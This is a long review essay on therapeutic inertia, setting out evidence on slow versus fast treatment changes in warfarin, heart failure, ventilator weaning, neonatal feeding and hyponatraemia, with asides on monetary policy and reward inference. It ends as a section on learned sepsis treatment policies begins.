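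The same behaviour can be sensible or careless depending on what the doctor already knows. Lebeau, Cadwallader and colleagues (2014), in *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care*, examined 89 articles and proposed splitting the concept into "appropriate inaction" and "inappropriate inertia". When a patient has a high blood pressure reading in the surgery, waiting for home measurements is appropriate because the reading may be misleading and the treatment may last for life. Asking for a third set of home measurements after the patient has already taken two is inertia. The two cases look the same in a database that records only the high reading and the unchanged prescription.

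Better measurements do not always lead doctors to act. *Clinical inertia in asthma* describes a telemonitoring study in which doctors received an alert when a patient's average blood pressure at home had been high for two weeks. Averaging over two weeks removes much of the noise, yet more than half of the doctors reported leaving the treatment alone because they judged the pressure acceptable. They may have been complacent, or had a reasonable target different from the one behind the alert.

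A change in the guidelines can also increase measured inertia without any change in what doctors do. Vatri, Faggiano and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Inertia in Lipid-Lowering Treatment*, point out that a stricter cholesterol target immediately puts more patients above it. For instance, if the LDL cholesterol target falls from 70 to 55 mg/dL, a patient at 65 no longer meets it, and a doctor who leaves that patient's treatment unchanged now counts as inert.

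Vatri and colleagues also give an invented case in which a small step is a form of inertia. A patient who has recently had an acute heart problem takes 20 mg of a statin and has an LDL of 68, against a target of 55. The doctor doubles the dose. Doubling a statin dose lowers LDL by only about another 6%, here to 64, while adding a second drug, ezetimibe, would lower it by about 25%, to 51. Since the doctor could have known this in advance, uncertainty about the effect does not justify the small step. The step would be protective only if the doctor had some other reason for it, such as a likely side effect of ezetimibe.

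Inertia can also keep patients on too much medicine. Vatri and colleagues use "reverse inertia" for a failure to reduce or stop a treatment that is no longer indicated or whose risks outweigh its benefits, which other authors call "therapeutic momentum". Records of patients who need less treatment can help distinguish a cautious doctor from one who simply renews prescriptions. Both may leave the dose unchanged when a patient needs more, but caution about side effects is a reason to cut the dose when the patient needs less.

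Interviews can uncover reasons that records omit. Win, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Enablers to Guideline-Directed Prescribing for Heart Failure*, spoke to 38 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in Singapore about a combination of four drug classes that reduces deaths. Six said explicitly that they preferred not to alter treatment in stable patients, citing safety, comfort and trust. One doctor said that a side effect from a new drug can make the patient and the family lose confidence. Participants also mentioned a lack of time to explain changes. The same unchanged prescription can therefore result from a danger to the patient, such as low blood pressure or falls, or from a shortage of time in the clinic.

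### Separating the decision to switch from the choice of drug

Treatment records for rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, show how strongly the current treatment predicts the next one. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) studied the treatment of 1,565 patients in an American registry, which recommends a visit every six months. Doctors chose among eight kinds of treatment. The researchers first modelled these choices with a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups by a series of questions and predicts the treatment for each group. Questions about the previous treatment dominated one side of the tree, splitting it into a separate branch for each type of treatment, and many of the same rules reappeared in every branch.

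Matsson and colleagues therefore used two trees. One predicts whether the doctor will change the treatment. The other learns only from visits at which the doctor did change it, and predicts the new treatment. If s is the probability of a change and q(a) is the probability that a doctor who makes a change will choose treatment a, then

P(same treatment) = 1 − s

P(new treatment a) = s × q(a)

Both s and q depend on the patient's state. In one large group of patients, s was generally below 7%. Predictive accuracy, on a standard measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, rose from 92.0 to 92.8, and a separate tree for each patient's first treatment raised it to 94.9. The same method brought no improvement for sepsis, probably because clinicians adjust fluids and drugs continuously instead of deciding every few months whether to switch.

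A low s does not measure how much doctors value continuity, because an effective treatment usually needs no change, as Matsson and colleagues note. Their model includes a score for disease activity, but a doctor may also know that the patient tolerates the drug well or dislikes injections.

The formula also shows how copying experts can exaggerate their inertia. Suppose doctors switch 30% of a certain group of patients to a different drug at each visit. A policy that always picks the doctors' most common action keeps every patient in that group on their current drug, and does so again at the next visit if their condition has not changed.

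Matsson and colleagues also estimated the effect of more frequent switching. When they added up to 0.5 to the probability of a switch, the estimated disease activity fell for most versions of their policy. This suggests that some patients stayed on a treatment too long, but the estimates became much less certain as the policy moved away from what doctors had done.

The uncertainty comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. It gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If doctors switch 5% of the time and the new policy switches 50% of the time, each switch multiplies a patient's weight by 10, so two switches multiply it by 100. A few unusual patients can then largely determine the estimate. For four policies that Matsson and colleagues trained by reinforcement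 learning on the arthritis data, the estimates were effectively based on only 3 to 7 patients, compared with 406 for the policy that always chose the most common treatment. Records therefore provide less evidence about a policy the further it departs from the experts' habits.

### Interest rates: inertia or persistent shocks?

Central banks usually change interest rates in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, often several times in the same direction. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Inertia* (1999), Woodford argues for such inertia on the grounds that spending depends on longer-term interest rates, which reflect what people expect the bank to do later. A rise of 0.25 points that people expect to last for four quarters raises the average rate over the year by as much as a rise of 1 point for one quarter. The bank can therefore influence spending without changing its rate sharply, if people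 expect it to keep the rate up.

Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2002 that much of the inertia in quarterly data may be an illusion. Let i*_t be the interest rate that an economist's rule prescribes in quarter t, given inflation and output, and let e_t be a new random disturbance. If the bank moves only part of the way from its last rate to the prescribed one, its actual rate is

i_t = ρ i_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) i*_t + e_t

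where ρ measures the inertia. Estimates of ρ are often around 0.8, which would mean that the bank closes only a fifth of the gap each quarter.

Now suppose that the bank has no attachment to its last rate. It sets i_t = i*_t + u_t, where u_t covers influences that the economist's rule leaves out, such as a credit crisis. These influences fade slowly, so u_t = ρ u_(t−1) + e_t. Since u_(t−1) is the gap between last quarter's actual and prescribed rates, substituting it gives

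i_t = ρ i_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) i*_t + ρ(i*_t − i*_(t−1)) + e_t

This is the inertia equation with one extra term, which depends on how much the prescribed rate has changed since the last quarter. Inflation and output usually move slowly, so the term is small. If ρ is 0.8 and the prescribed rate rises by 0.1 points, the extra term is only 0.08 points. A sudden jump in the prescribed rate from 2% to 4% would make the two explanations easy to tell apart, but jumps of that size are rare. Ignoring new disturbances, an inertial bank that started at 2% would set 2.4%, 2.7% and 3.0% over the next three quarters, while a bank without inertia would go straight to 4%.

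Rudebusch also looked for evidence in the bond market. If the bank closed a fifth of the gap each quarter, investors should be able to predict many of its moves well in advance, but he found little sign that they could do so more than a few months ahead. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Are Target Interest Rate Changes So Persistent?* (2012). They used the US Federal Reserve's own forecasts, which capture more of what its officials knew at the time, and found more support for inertia than for persistent shocks.

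### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. In one common version, the maximum-entropy method, the probability of choosing an option in a single decision is proportional to e^R, where R is the option's total reward. If one of two options has a total reward 1 higher than the other, experts would choose it about 2.7 times as often, or 73% of the time. For a series of decisions, the algorithm adjusts the reward function until its predicted behaviour leads patients into each condition about as often as in the records.

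Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, applied this method to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They grouped vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states and learned a reward for each state. Because the method assumes that experts are nearly optimal, the researchers tried to remove poor decisions. They calculated how much expected reward each patient's clinicians had lost by not taking the best available actions, discarded the half of the records with the largest losses and learned the reward again from the rest.

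The second reward identified severe illness more clearly among the patients with low blood pressure. In the 25 states with the lowest rewards, the average level of ALT, an enzyme that rises when the liver is damaged, was 813 units per litre, compared with 400 under the first reward. But neither reward could reveal a preference for small steps, because both depended only on the patient's state, and the recorded actions showed which types of treatment a patient received but not the dose. Raising norepinephrine from 4 to 5 would have been recorded as the same action as raising it from 4 to 10.

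The pruning may also favour habit, because Bovenzi and colleagues judge clinicians by a standard derived from their peers' behaviour. If most clinicians act too slowly, one who rightly acts faster may look mistaken, and the algorithm may discard her records.

A designer could add the dose and the previous dose to the data, but many rewards would still fit. Suppose patients in a certain condition are receiving a dose of 4, and nurses who can choose 5 or 10 choose 5 in 73% of cases. The total reward for choosing 5 must then be higher by 1. Perhaps the nurses have no preference for small changes and consider the results of 5 better by 1. Or they may consider the results of 10 better by 1.5 but also dislike changes, with a penalty of 0.5 per unit. The penalty is then 0.5 for moving to 5 and 3 for moving to 10, so the total reward for 5 is again higher by 1.

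The two explanations predict different choices for patients in the same condition who are on a dose of 9. Nurses indifferent to changes would still choose 5 in 73% of cases. Nurses who dislike changes would choose 10 in 95% of cases, because it would now be ahead by 3. Records of similar patients on different doses could therefore reveal the penalty if the nurses' reasons for the earlier doses were recorded too. But a patient on 9 is probably sicker than one on 4 in ways the chart omits, and even a nurse indifferent to changes would give that patient more of the drug. Unrecorded illness then has the same effect as the persistent shocks in Rudebusch's argument.

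Even with complete records of patients' conditions, a researcher could not distinguish a nurse who values steadiness from one who fears that abrupt changes do harm. Both nurses' rewards include a penalty that grows with the size of the change, and their choices reveal only the total penalty. To tell the nurses apart, the researcher would need to measure the harm separately or ask them.

Some differences between rewards have no effect on the best policy at all. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a result from 1999 about adding the following term to the reward at each step:

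γΦ(s_(k+1)) − Φ(s_k)

Here Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. When γ is below 1 and the decisions continue indefinitely, every Φ except the first is added once and subtracted once in the discounted total, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and no action can change it. Suppose the state includes the last dose and Φ equals that dose. The added term is then the new dose multiplied by γ, minus the old dose. This looks like a preference for raising doses, but the best policy is the same with or without it.

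An action-change penalty does not cancel in this way, because raising a dose and lowering it again incurs the penalty twice. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best, but a designer can't infer its weight from the experts' behaviour without knowing how they value the results.

### Status quo bias

Some inertia may come from status quo bias, a term that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 1988. An experimenter can test for this bias by choosing the starting point, which removes the main difficulty with records.

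In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), Jack Knetsch gave each student in one group a coffee mug and offered to exchange it for a large chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. Another group started with the chocolate, and only 10% exchanged it for the mug. In a third group, which started with neither, 56% chose the mug. Since Knetsch decided who started with what, different tastes are unlikely to explain the gap between 89% and 10%. Swapping a mug for chocolate also takes little effort and does no harm, so the students had little practical reason to keep what they were given.

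Experience may weaken the bias. John List ran a similar experiment at a sports-card market, described in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). About 45% of professional dealers exchanged the item he gave them, compared with about 23% of other visitors. Without the bias, about 50% should have exchanged it. But dealers trade all the time and soon discover whether a trade was good, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether changing a drug prevented a heart attack.

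Vatri and colleagues describe a similar tendency in medicine. Doctors may see changing a long-standing, well-tolerated treatment as risky and inaction as safe, and some renew prescriptions without checking the latest results. To test for status quo bias, a researcher could show doctors descriptions of the same patient that differ only in which of two drugs the patient currently takes. Each description would say that the patient has tolerated both drugs equally well. If doctors chose each drug more often when it was the current one, that would show a preference for continuity. This preference could still protect patients if switching does harm, but only trials that compare faster and slower changes of treatment can establish whether it does.

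## Medical studies that compared slow with fast changes

When researchers randomly assign patients to slow or fast changes, doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a speed can't explain the difference in results. Such trials exist for heart failure drugs, weaning patients off breathing machines and feeding premature babies. Research on warfarin, a blood thinner, includes a small trial of whether to change the dose at all and two large observational studies. Doctors disagree most about how fast to correct low blood sodium, and the evidence on speed is still observational in that case.

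### Warfarin: when to leave the dose alone

Doctors measure warfarin's effect with the INR, a number that rises as the blood takes longer to clot. Most patients should stay between 2.0 and 3.0, because a lower INR raises the risk of clots and a higher one raises the risk of bleeding. Diet, other medicines, missed tablets and illness all change the INR. However, *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy* (Witt, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that clinicians can find no reason for nearly half of the readings outside the range.

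*Warfarin Management with Mild Elevation of INR* (Miller, 2003) summarises a randomised trial by Banet and colleagues. The trial randomised eight health centres rather than individual patients, and included 231 patients without symptoms whose INR had risen to between 3.2 and 3.4. Four centres were given access to a telephone service whose protocol was to keep the dose the same unless there was a clinical reason to cut it. At the other four, the patients' own doctors chose the dose and cut it more often. The median INR at the next test did not differ between the two groups.

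The results by size of dose cut are more striking. Patients whose dose stayed the same had a median INR of 2.7 at the next test. After a cut of up to 20% it was 2.5, and after a cut of 21% to 43% it was 1.7, below the target range. But doctors chose these cuts, so the patients who received large ones may have differed from the rest. Other weaknesses are that the trial randomised only eight centres and that the telephone staff also rang every patient to ask about causes and bleeding. The researchers recorded adverse events only in that group, where one patient had a nosebleed within 30 days.

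The fall to 2.7 without any change of dose suggests that much of the original deviation was noise. If these patients' usual INR was 2.5, the middle of the range, a reading of 3.3 was 0.8 too high. Only 0.2 of that remained at the next test, so three-quarters of the deviation had passed by itself. A doctor who cut the dose by 10% and then saw a reading of 2.5 might credit the cut with the whole improvement, which is the mistake Deming's funnel illustrates.

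In *Warfarin dose management affects INR control* (2009), Rose, Ozonoff and colleagues studied how far the INR should stray before clinicians change the dose. They followed 3,961 patients at 94 American community clinics for an average of 15 months. Clinicians typically changed the dose when the INR was 1.8 or lower, or 3.2 or higher, and their patients spent 68% of the time in range. Using a model, the researchers predicted that this would rise to 74% if clinicians waited until the INR reached 1.7 or 3.3. In control theory terms, the best deadband was slightly wider than the one clinicians used, and both were wider than the target range.

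Rose and colleagues also predicted how many dose changes each patient would receive under typical practice. Patients who had about that many spent 70.1% of the time in range, compared with 65.8% for those with fewer and 62.0% for those with more. Too little adjustment therefore seemed to do harm as well. But nobody assigned these patients to different numbers of changes, and someone whose health is unstable may need many changes and still spend little time in range. The predicted gain of 6 percentage points is also large for moving each threshold by only 0.1. Rose and colleagues asked for a randomised trial to confirm it.

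A later, larger study found that changing the dose made little difference to the next reading. Remer, Gu and colleagues, in *Management strategies following slightly out-of-range INRs*, analysed 45,351 readings from 8,288 patients in a Michigan registry, all between 1.50 and 1.99 or between 3.01 and 3.49. The next reading had a 60.0% chance of being in range after a dose change and a 58.9% chance after waiting. If the difference is real, doctors would have to change about 90 doses to bring one more reading into range. This comparison wasn't randomised either. Doctors may have left the dose alone mainly when they knew of a temporary cause, such as a missed tablet, which would make waiting look better than it would be for everyone. The study measured only the next reading, not bleeding or clots.

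These results support the idea that doctors show inertia with warfarin because they are uncertain which deviations will pass. If they knew, they would change the dose only for the others. They lose little by waiting, because the drug acts slowly and, according to Witt and colleagues, an isolated low reading does not seem to raise the risk of clots by much.

At the start of treatment, however, clinicians make large changes to the warfarin dose. A patient who already has a clot needs an adequate INR soon, because a delay predicts further clots. In one schedule that Witt and colleagues reproduce, the patient takes 5 mg on each of the first two days. If the INR is still below 1.5 on the third day, the dose doubles to 10 mg. If it is above 3.0, the patient takes none that day. Clinicians test the INR daily during this period, and an injected blood thinner protects the patient until warfarin takes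 effect. A low INR is not puzzling at this stage, because the patient has only just started the drug.

### Heart failure: a fast schedule with close follow-up

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Several classes of drug prolong life, but they can also lower blood pressure too far, slow the heart, impair kidney function or disturb blood potassium. For many years doctors raised the doses slowly. *High-intensity care for GDMT titration* (Biegus, Pagnesi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an unwritten rule meant to minimise complications. It estimates that patients may need two to three months to reach full doses if doctors introduce the drugs one after another.

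Many patients never reach the target doses. In an American registry of more than 3,500 outpatients, only 1.1% of those eligible for three of the main drug classes were taking the target dose of all three. Until recently, doctors also had hardly any trial evidence on how fast to increase doses that might have prompted them to raise a stable patient's doses.

The usual order of the drugs also owes much to history. Researchers tested each new class in patients already taking the older ones, and doctors then prescribed the classes in order of discovery. Malgie, Clephas and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*, find little theoretical basis for this order. They cite a trial in which starting with a beta-blocker, the second class to arrive, worked as well as starting with the first. In a survey they describe, most of the 615 cardiologists preferred the traditional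 order, although 84% thought it realistic to start all four of today's main classes during one hospital stay.

The STRONG-HF trial, reported by Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues in *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies*, directly compared fast dose increases with usual care. It enrolled 1,078 patients in 87 hospitals in 14 countries. All had been admitted with acute heart failure, had since stabilised and were on less than full treatment. Shortly before discharge, the researchers randomly assigned 542 to the fast schedule and 536 to usual care. The fast schedule raised three classes of drug to half the full dose immediately and to the full dose two weeks later.

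After 180 days, 15.2% of the fast group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of the usual-care group. That is one fewer death or readmission for about every 12 patients. The difference was large enough that the trial's safety board recommended stopping it early. The fast group had more adverse events in the first 90 days (41% against 29%), so the fear of side effects had some basis, but serious adverse events were about equally common (16% against 17%).

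The fast group also saw doctors far more often, which is the trial's main weakness as evidence about speed. Cotter, Deniau and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission*, report that patients in the fast group had visits 1, 2, 3 and 6 weeks after randomisation, while the others had the usual local follow-up until day 90. At an extra visit, a doctor might notice swelling, a missed prescription or an infection, and catching any of these could prevent a readmission without a higher dose. Malgie and colleagues observe that the visits did not lead to significantly more changes in diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid, so extra treatment of swelling is a less likely explanation, but the others remain possible.

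The two groups also differed in how much treatment they received. After 90 days, 49% of the fast group were on the full dose of a beta-blocker, compared with 4% under usual care. For drugs that block the renin-angiotensin hormone system, the figures were 55% and 2%. Most patients under usual care were still far below the full doses. Because the fast group received both higher doses and more attention, the trial cannot isolate the effect of speed. Patients and doctors also knew who was in which group, and trials that stop early, as this one did, tend to overestimate benefits.

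The fast schedule included rules for slowing down. If a patient's systolic blood pressure fell below 95 mmHg, potassium rose above 5.0 mmol/L or kidney function became too poor, doctors did not raise the drugs most likely to make the problem worse. If a blood marker of strain on the heart had risen by more than 10% since before discharge, they kept the beta-blocker dose the same and gave more diuretic. They checked patients a week after any increase. Two weeks after discharge, only 43% of the fast group averaged at least 90% of the full doses, and another 49% averaged between half and 90%.

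Cotter and colleagues found that, within the fast group too, patients on higher doses did better. But these patients had started with higher blood pressure, and doctors raised the doses of sicker patients less. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as one based on hospital records, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

STRONG-HF suggests that much of the usual slowness in raising heart failure doses came from habit or an exaggerated fear of side effects. Biegus and colleagues, several of whom ran the trial, conclude that doctors' attitudes are a greater obstacle to full doses than patients' physiology. This is plausible for patients who are seen every week or two. A fully informed doctor would still raise doses more slowly for a patient with low blood pressure, as the trial's protocol did.

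### Breathing machines and premature babies

Intensive-care doctors long thought that patients needed to come off a ventilator gradually. Esteban and colleagues (1995), in *A Comparison of Four Methods of Weaning Patients from Mechanical Ventilation*, studied 546 patients whose doctors considered them ready to begin coming off the ventilator. They first let each patient breathe without the machine's help for up to two hours. 416 patients managed this without distress, which suggests that most patients at this stage did not need a gradual reduction in support.

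The researchers randomly assigned the other 130 patients to one of four methods. In the two gradual methods, staff reduced either the number of breaths the machine delivered, usually by 2 to 4 a minute at least twice a day, or the pressure with which it assisted each breath. In the other two, staff kept patients on full support for most of the day and removed it to test unaided breathing, either once or several times a day.

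The median time to successful weaning was five days when staff reduced the number of breaths, four when they reduced the pressure and three with either kind of test. Patients with one test a day came off the ventilator at nearly three times the rate of those whose breaths were reduced and about twice the rate of those whose pressure was reduced. The trial was small, with only about 30 patients for each method, which is its main weakness. Brochard and colleagues had ranked the methods differently a year earlier, after a trial in which gradually reducing the pressure worked best.

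The trial by Esteban and colleagues supports the view that habit explains gradual weaning, at least for many patients. It also shows how a large step can be safe and informative. Removing all support reveals whether the patient can breathe alone, which lowering it by a tenth does not. A nurse or doctor at the bedside can restore the support within moments if the patient struggles.

In premature babies, the harm that doctors fear is harder to undo. Doctors increase milk feeds slowly to try to prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous inflammation that can destroy part of the bowel. But slow increases also prolong feeding through a vein, which can cause infections. In the SIFT trial, Dorling and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,804 very premature or very small babies in Britain and Ireland to daily increases of either 18 or 30 millilitres of milk per kilogram of body weight. The faster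 group typically reached full feeds after 7 days and the slower group after 10.

Slow increases did not give the intended protection against the bowel disease, which affected 5.6% of the slow group and 5.0% of the fast group. Serious infections were also about equally common (31.1% and 29.8%), although fast increases were meant to prevent them. At the age of two, 68.1% of the slow group and 65.5% of the fast group had survived without moderate or severe disability, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial's main limitation is that staff knew which rate each baby received. Fast increases could still do a small amount of harm, since moderate or severe movement problems were somewhat more common in the fast group. The result suggests that slow increases are a habit rather than a protection against bowel disease, but it gives no strong reason to go faster.

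### Low blood sodium: the contested case

Blood normally contains 135 to 145 millimoles of sodium per litre (mmol/L). A level below about 120 is severely low. Water moves from the blood into the cells, the brain swells, and the patient may have seizures or die. The brain adapts by shedding salts and other dissolved substances from its cells, mostly within 48 hours. If treatment then raises blood sodium too fast, water leaves the adapted cells and they shrink. In some patients this destroys the insulation around nerve fibres, an injury called *osmotic demyelination syndrome* that can cause permanent disability or death.

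Guidelines therefore limit the speed of correction. Reis, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality*, describe how the recommended rate fell from 1 mmol/L an hour to less than half that. American guidelines from 2013 advise a rise of no more than 8 mmol/L a day for patients at high risk of the brain injury. But Garrett, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotonic Hyponatremia*, explain that guidelines also recommend a quick first rise of 4 to 6 mmol/L when symptoms are severe. Under this advice, correction slows once the immediate danger has passed.

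#### What the cohorts found

Several large observational studies cast doubt on the limits. *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis* (2023) covers 3,274 patients with sodium below 120 mmol/L. Patients were less likely to die in hospital when their sodium rose by more than 10 mmol/L in a day than when it rose by 6 to 10, and more likely to die when it rose by less than 6. Kaiser Permanente's *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes* describes the largest single study so far, of 13,988 patients in northern California. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death or a delayed neurological problem within 90 days was 9.0 percentage points lower with a rise above 12 mmol/L a day than with one below 8, according to HealthDay's *Risk for poor outcomes lower with faster sodium correction in severe hyponatremia*.

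*Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (2025) combines 16 cohorts totalling 11,811 patients. Fast correction was associated with 32 fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than slow correction, and with 221 fewer than very slow correction. Speed alone is unlikely to explain the larger difference. Many of the patients with very slow correction were probably sicker to begin with.

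The evidence on brain injury is thin because the injury is rare. *Rate of Sodium Correction and Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Severe Hyponatremia* (See, Chang and colleagues, 2024) combined seven cohorts and found 29 cases among 6,032 patients. Fast correction was associated with about four times the risk, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.2 to 13 times. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, six of the seven injured patients had sodium rises of more than 8 mmol/L in a day. In the American cohort from 2023, five of the seven injured patients had stayed at or below that rate. Of the 28 injured patients whom See and colleagues could examine, 25 had at least one other risk factor: alcohol use disorder, low potassium, cirrhosis or an initial sodium below 105 mmol/L.

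If half of the patients in See and colleagues' cohorts had a fast correction and it quadrupled the risk, the injury would affect roughly 2 in 1,000 patients with slow correction and 8 in 1,000 with fast correction, so speed would cause about 6 extra injuries per 1,000. The apparent reduction in deaths with fast correction is larger, at 32 per 1,000. Even if each injury were as bad as a death, fast correction would be better for the average patient if it caused more than about a fifth of that reduction. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether speed saves lives. The balance could differ for a malnourished patient with alcohol use disorder, whose risk of injury is much higher.

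#### Why faster correction may only look better

Patients whose sodium rises fast often have a condition that is easy to reverse. Reis and colleagues give the example of someone who is short of fluid. The shortage triggers a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water, which dilutes the blood. Once a drip of ordinary saline has replaced the fluid, the hormone's level falls, the kidneys expel the surplus water and the sodium may rise quickly, even though nobody chose a fast correction. To slow the rise, doctors have to intervene again, for example by giving water or a drug that imitates the hormone. Keeping changes in the patient's blood small can therefore require larger changes in treatment.

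Advanced liver disease can make sodium hard to raise whatever the doctor does, and it can itself be fatal. Gomes (2026), in *Hyponatremia and the risk of Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome*, adds that doctors deliberately correct sodium more slowly in frail patients. Sicker patients therefore tend to be corrected slowly, which makes fast correction look safer than it is.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have a reversible cause and 5% of them die, while another 1,000 have a grave underlying illness and 25% of them die. Speed makes no difference to anyone. But sodium rises fast in 70% of the first group and only 30% of the second. Then

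- with fast correction, 35 + 75 = 110 of 1,000 patients die, or 11%;
- with slow correction, 15 + 175 = 190 of 1,000 patients die, or 19%.

Fast correction appears to prevent 80 deaths per 1,000, although it prevents none. Most of these studies adjust for the illnesses that researchers know about, but records seldom show how sick a patient really is.

Two smaller studies suggest that this happens in practice. Reis and colleagues followed 362 patients in two Brazilian hospitals. Among those whose sodium rose faster than the guidelines allow, 16.4% died, compared with 32.4% of the others. Two specialists reviewed all 95 deaths and found that most were due to infection or cancer. Low sodium might have contributed to only five deaths, one after fast correction (0.7% of that group) and four after slower correction (1.8%). Even if faster treatment could have prevented that difference, it would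 explain only about 1 of the 16 percentage points between the two groups' death rates. However, the reviewers judged causes of death from records and could have missed subtler effects of low sodium.

*A Reassessment of Sodium Correction Rates and Hospital Length of Stay* (Gottlieb and Celi, 2024) used the records of 419 patients at a Boston hospital. Fast sodium correction was associated with a stay 2.8 days shorter than moderate correction. Adjusting for the main diagnosis reduced the difference to 1.6 days, and neither figure was statistically significant. The sample was too small to determine whether the correction rate affected deaths.

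#### The randomised evidence up to late 2026

*A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients* (Refardt, February 2026) compared targeted treatment of low sodium with routine care in 2,173 patients at nine European centres. It did not compare fast with slow correction. In the targeted group, a specialist team looked for the cause and adjusted the treatment every day. The team stepped up treatment when sodium rose by less than 2 mmol/L a day and stopped it when the rise exceeded 12. Sodium returned to normal in 60.4% of the team's patients and 46.2% of those who received routine care. Within 30 days, 20.5% of the team's patients and 21.8% of the others had died or returned to hospital, a difference that could be chance.

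Only 6% of the patients had severe low sodium, and the average peak rise was similar in the two groups (10.0 and 8.7 mmol/L), so the result doesn't settle the argument about how fast to correct sodium. It is also weaker evidence against the cohorts than it seems. As in earlier studies, patients who left hospital with normal sodium had a lower risk of death or readmission, by about 5 percentage points on a rough calculation. The specialist team raised the share of such patients by 19 points. Even if normal sodium caused the whole 5-point difference, the two groups should have differed by only about 1 point (0.19 × 5), which the trial was too small to detect.

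In October 2026, Garrett and colleagues still listed randomised trials of fast against slow correction among the research that doctors need. Until such a trial is done, the case for the limits depends on the mechanism of injury, animal experiments and the severity of the injury, which is rare. Gomes gives this severity as the main reason for the guidelines' caution.

The limits fit the explanation that large changes carry a hidden risk. A fully informed doctor would raise sodium slowly in a patient who was prone to the injury and whose brain had adapted to the low level. She would raise it quickly in a runner who had drunk too much water that afternoon, because the runner's brain would not have had time to adapt. Doctors often don't know how long a patient's sodium has been low, so they also raise it slowly in some people who would be better off with faster treatment.

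### ACCORD: a warning about targets

Trials of intensive treatment may compare different targets, even when they seem to compare different speeds of change. The ACCORD trial, whose main results appeared in 2008, included 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two targets for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The target was below 6.0% for the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% for the other. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the other. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early.

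Intensive treatment combined more drugs, lower blood sugar and a faster fall in blood sugar, so the trial cannot show which of these caused the harm. In a later analysis, Riddle and colleagues (2010) did not find that a rapid early fall explained the deaths. The extra risk appeared in patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. But this comparison was not randomised, so patients whose blood sugar resisted treatment may have been sicker in other ways.

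Given this result, a doctor who left a patient like those in ACCORD at 7.2% may have been right, even though researchers using a target of 6.0% would count this as therapeutic inertia. Without other evidence that a target is good for the patient, a study of how slowly doctors approach it cannot show that they should move faster.

### Why the answers differ

| | What the studies favour | How soon trouble shows | Can doctors undo the harm? | Monitoring |
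|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warfarin, INR slightly off** | waiting | days | usually, if they catch it before a clot or bleed | a new test within two weeks |
| **Heart failure drugs** | fast increases | about a week | mostly, by lowering the dose | four visits in six weeks |
| **Ventilator** | a daily test without support | two hours or less | usually, by restoring support | constant |
| **Milk for premature babies** | neither speed clearly | days | not always | daily |
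| **Long-standing low sodium** | contested | days | often not | repeated blood tests |

Random variation in a test result matters most when that result is the only reason to change treatment. A slightly high INR may be temporary, so a doctor who waits for another test learns whether the dose needs correcting. But when a heart failure patient is on a quarter of the recommended dose, the doctor already knows the exact shortfall, and waiting another month will not show that it was a chance fluctuation.

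STRONG-HF doubled doses and then checked patients a week later, so that low blood pressure or high potassium had time to appear. With sodium, a blood test shows within hours how fast the level is rising, but the brain injury from a rapid rise takes days to appear. Doctors can lower the sodium again if they notice the rapid rise in time, but once symptoms appear it is usually too late.

Both slow and fast changes can cause irreversible harm. In the weeks after a hospital stay for heart failure, patients kept on low doses to avoid dizziness and other mostly reversible side effects may die. Correcting low sodium too quickly or too slowly might do permanent damage, which is why the missing trial matters so much.

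Close monitoring made the large steps acceptable. Clinicians observed patients constantly during the ventilator tests, and the heart failure schedule included blood tests and rules for when not to raise the dose. STRONG-HF therefore does not support doubling the same doses and then waiting three months to see the patient again.

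## Hospital data: learned treatment policies compared with clinicians

Policies trained on hospital records recommend far more abrupt dose changes than the clinicians in those records made. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, which clinicians treat with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. The studies compare a policy's recommendations with recorded treatment, without testing the abrupt changes on patients, so researchers can only estimate whether these would help or harm.

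### How researchers train a sepsis policy

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, later rebuilt it from the published code. The method has five steps:

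1. Divide each patient's stay into blocks of four hours, up to a maximum of 20 blocks.
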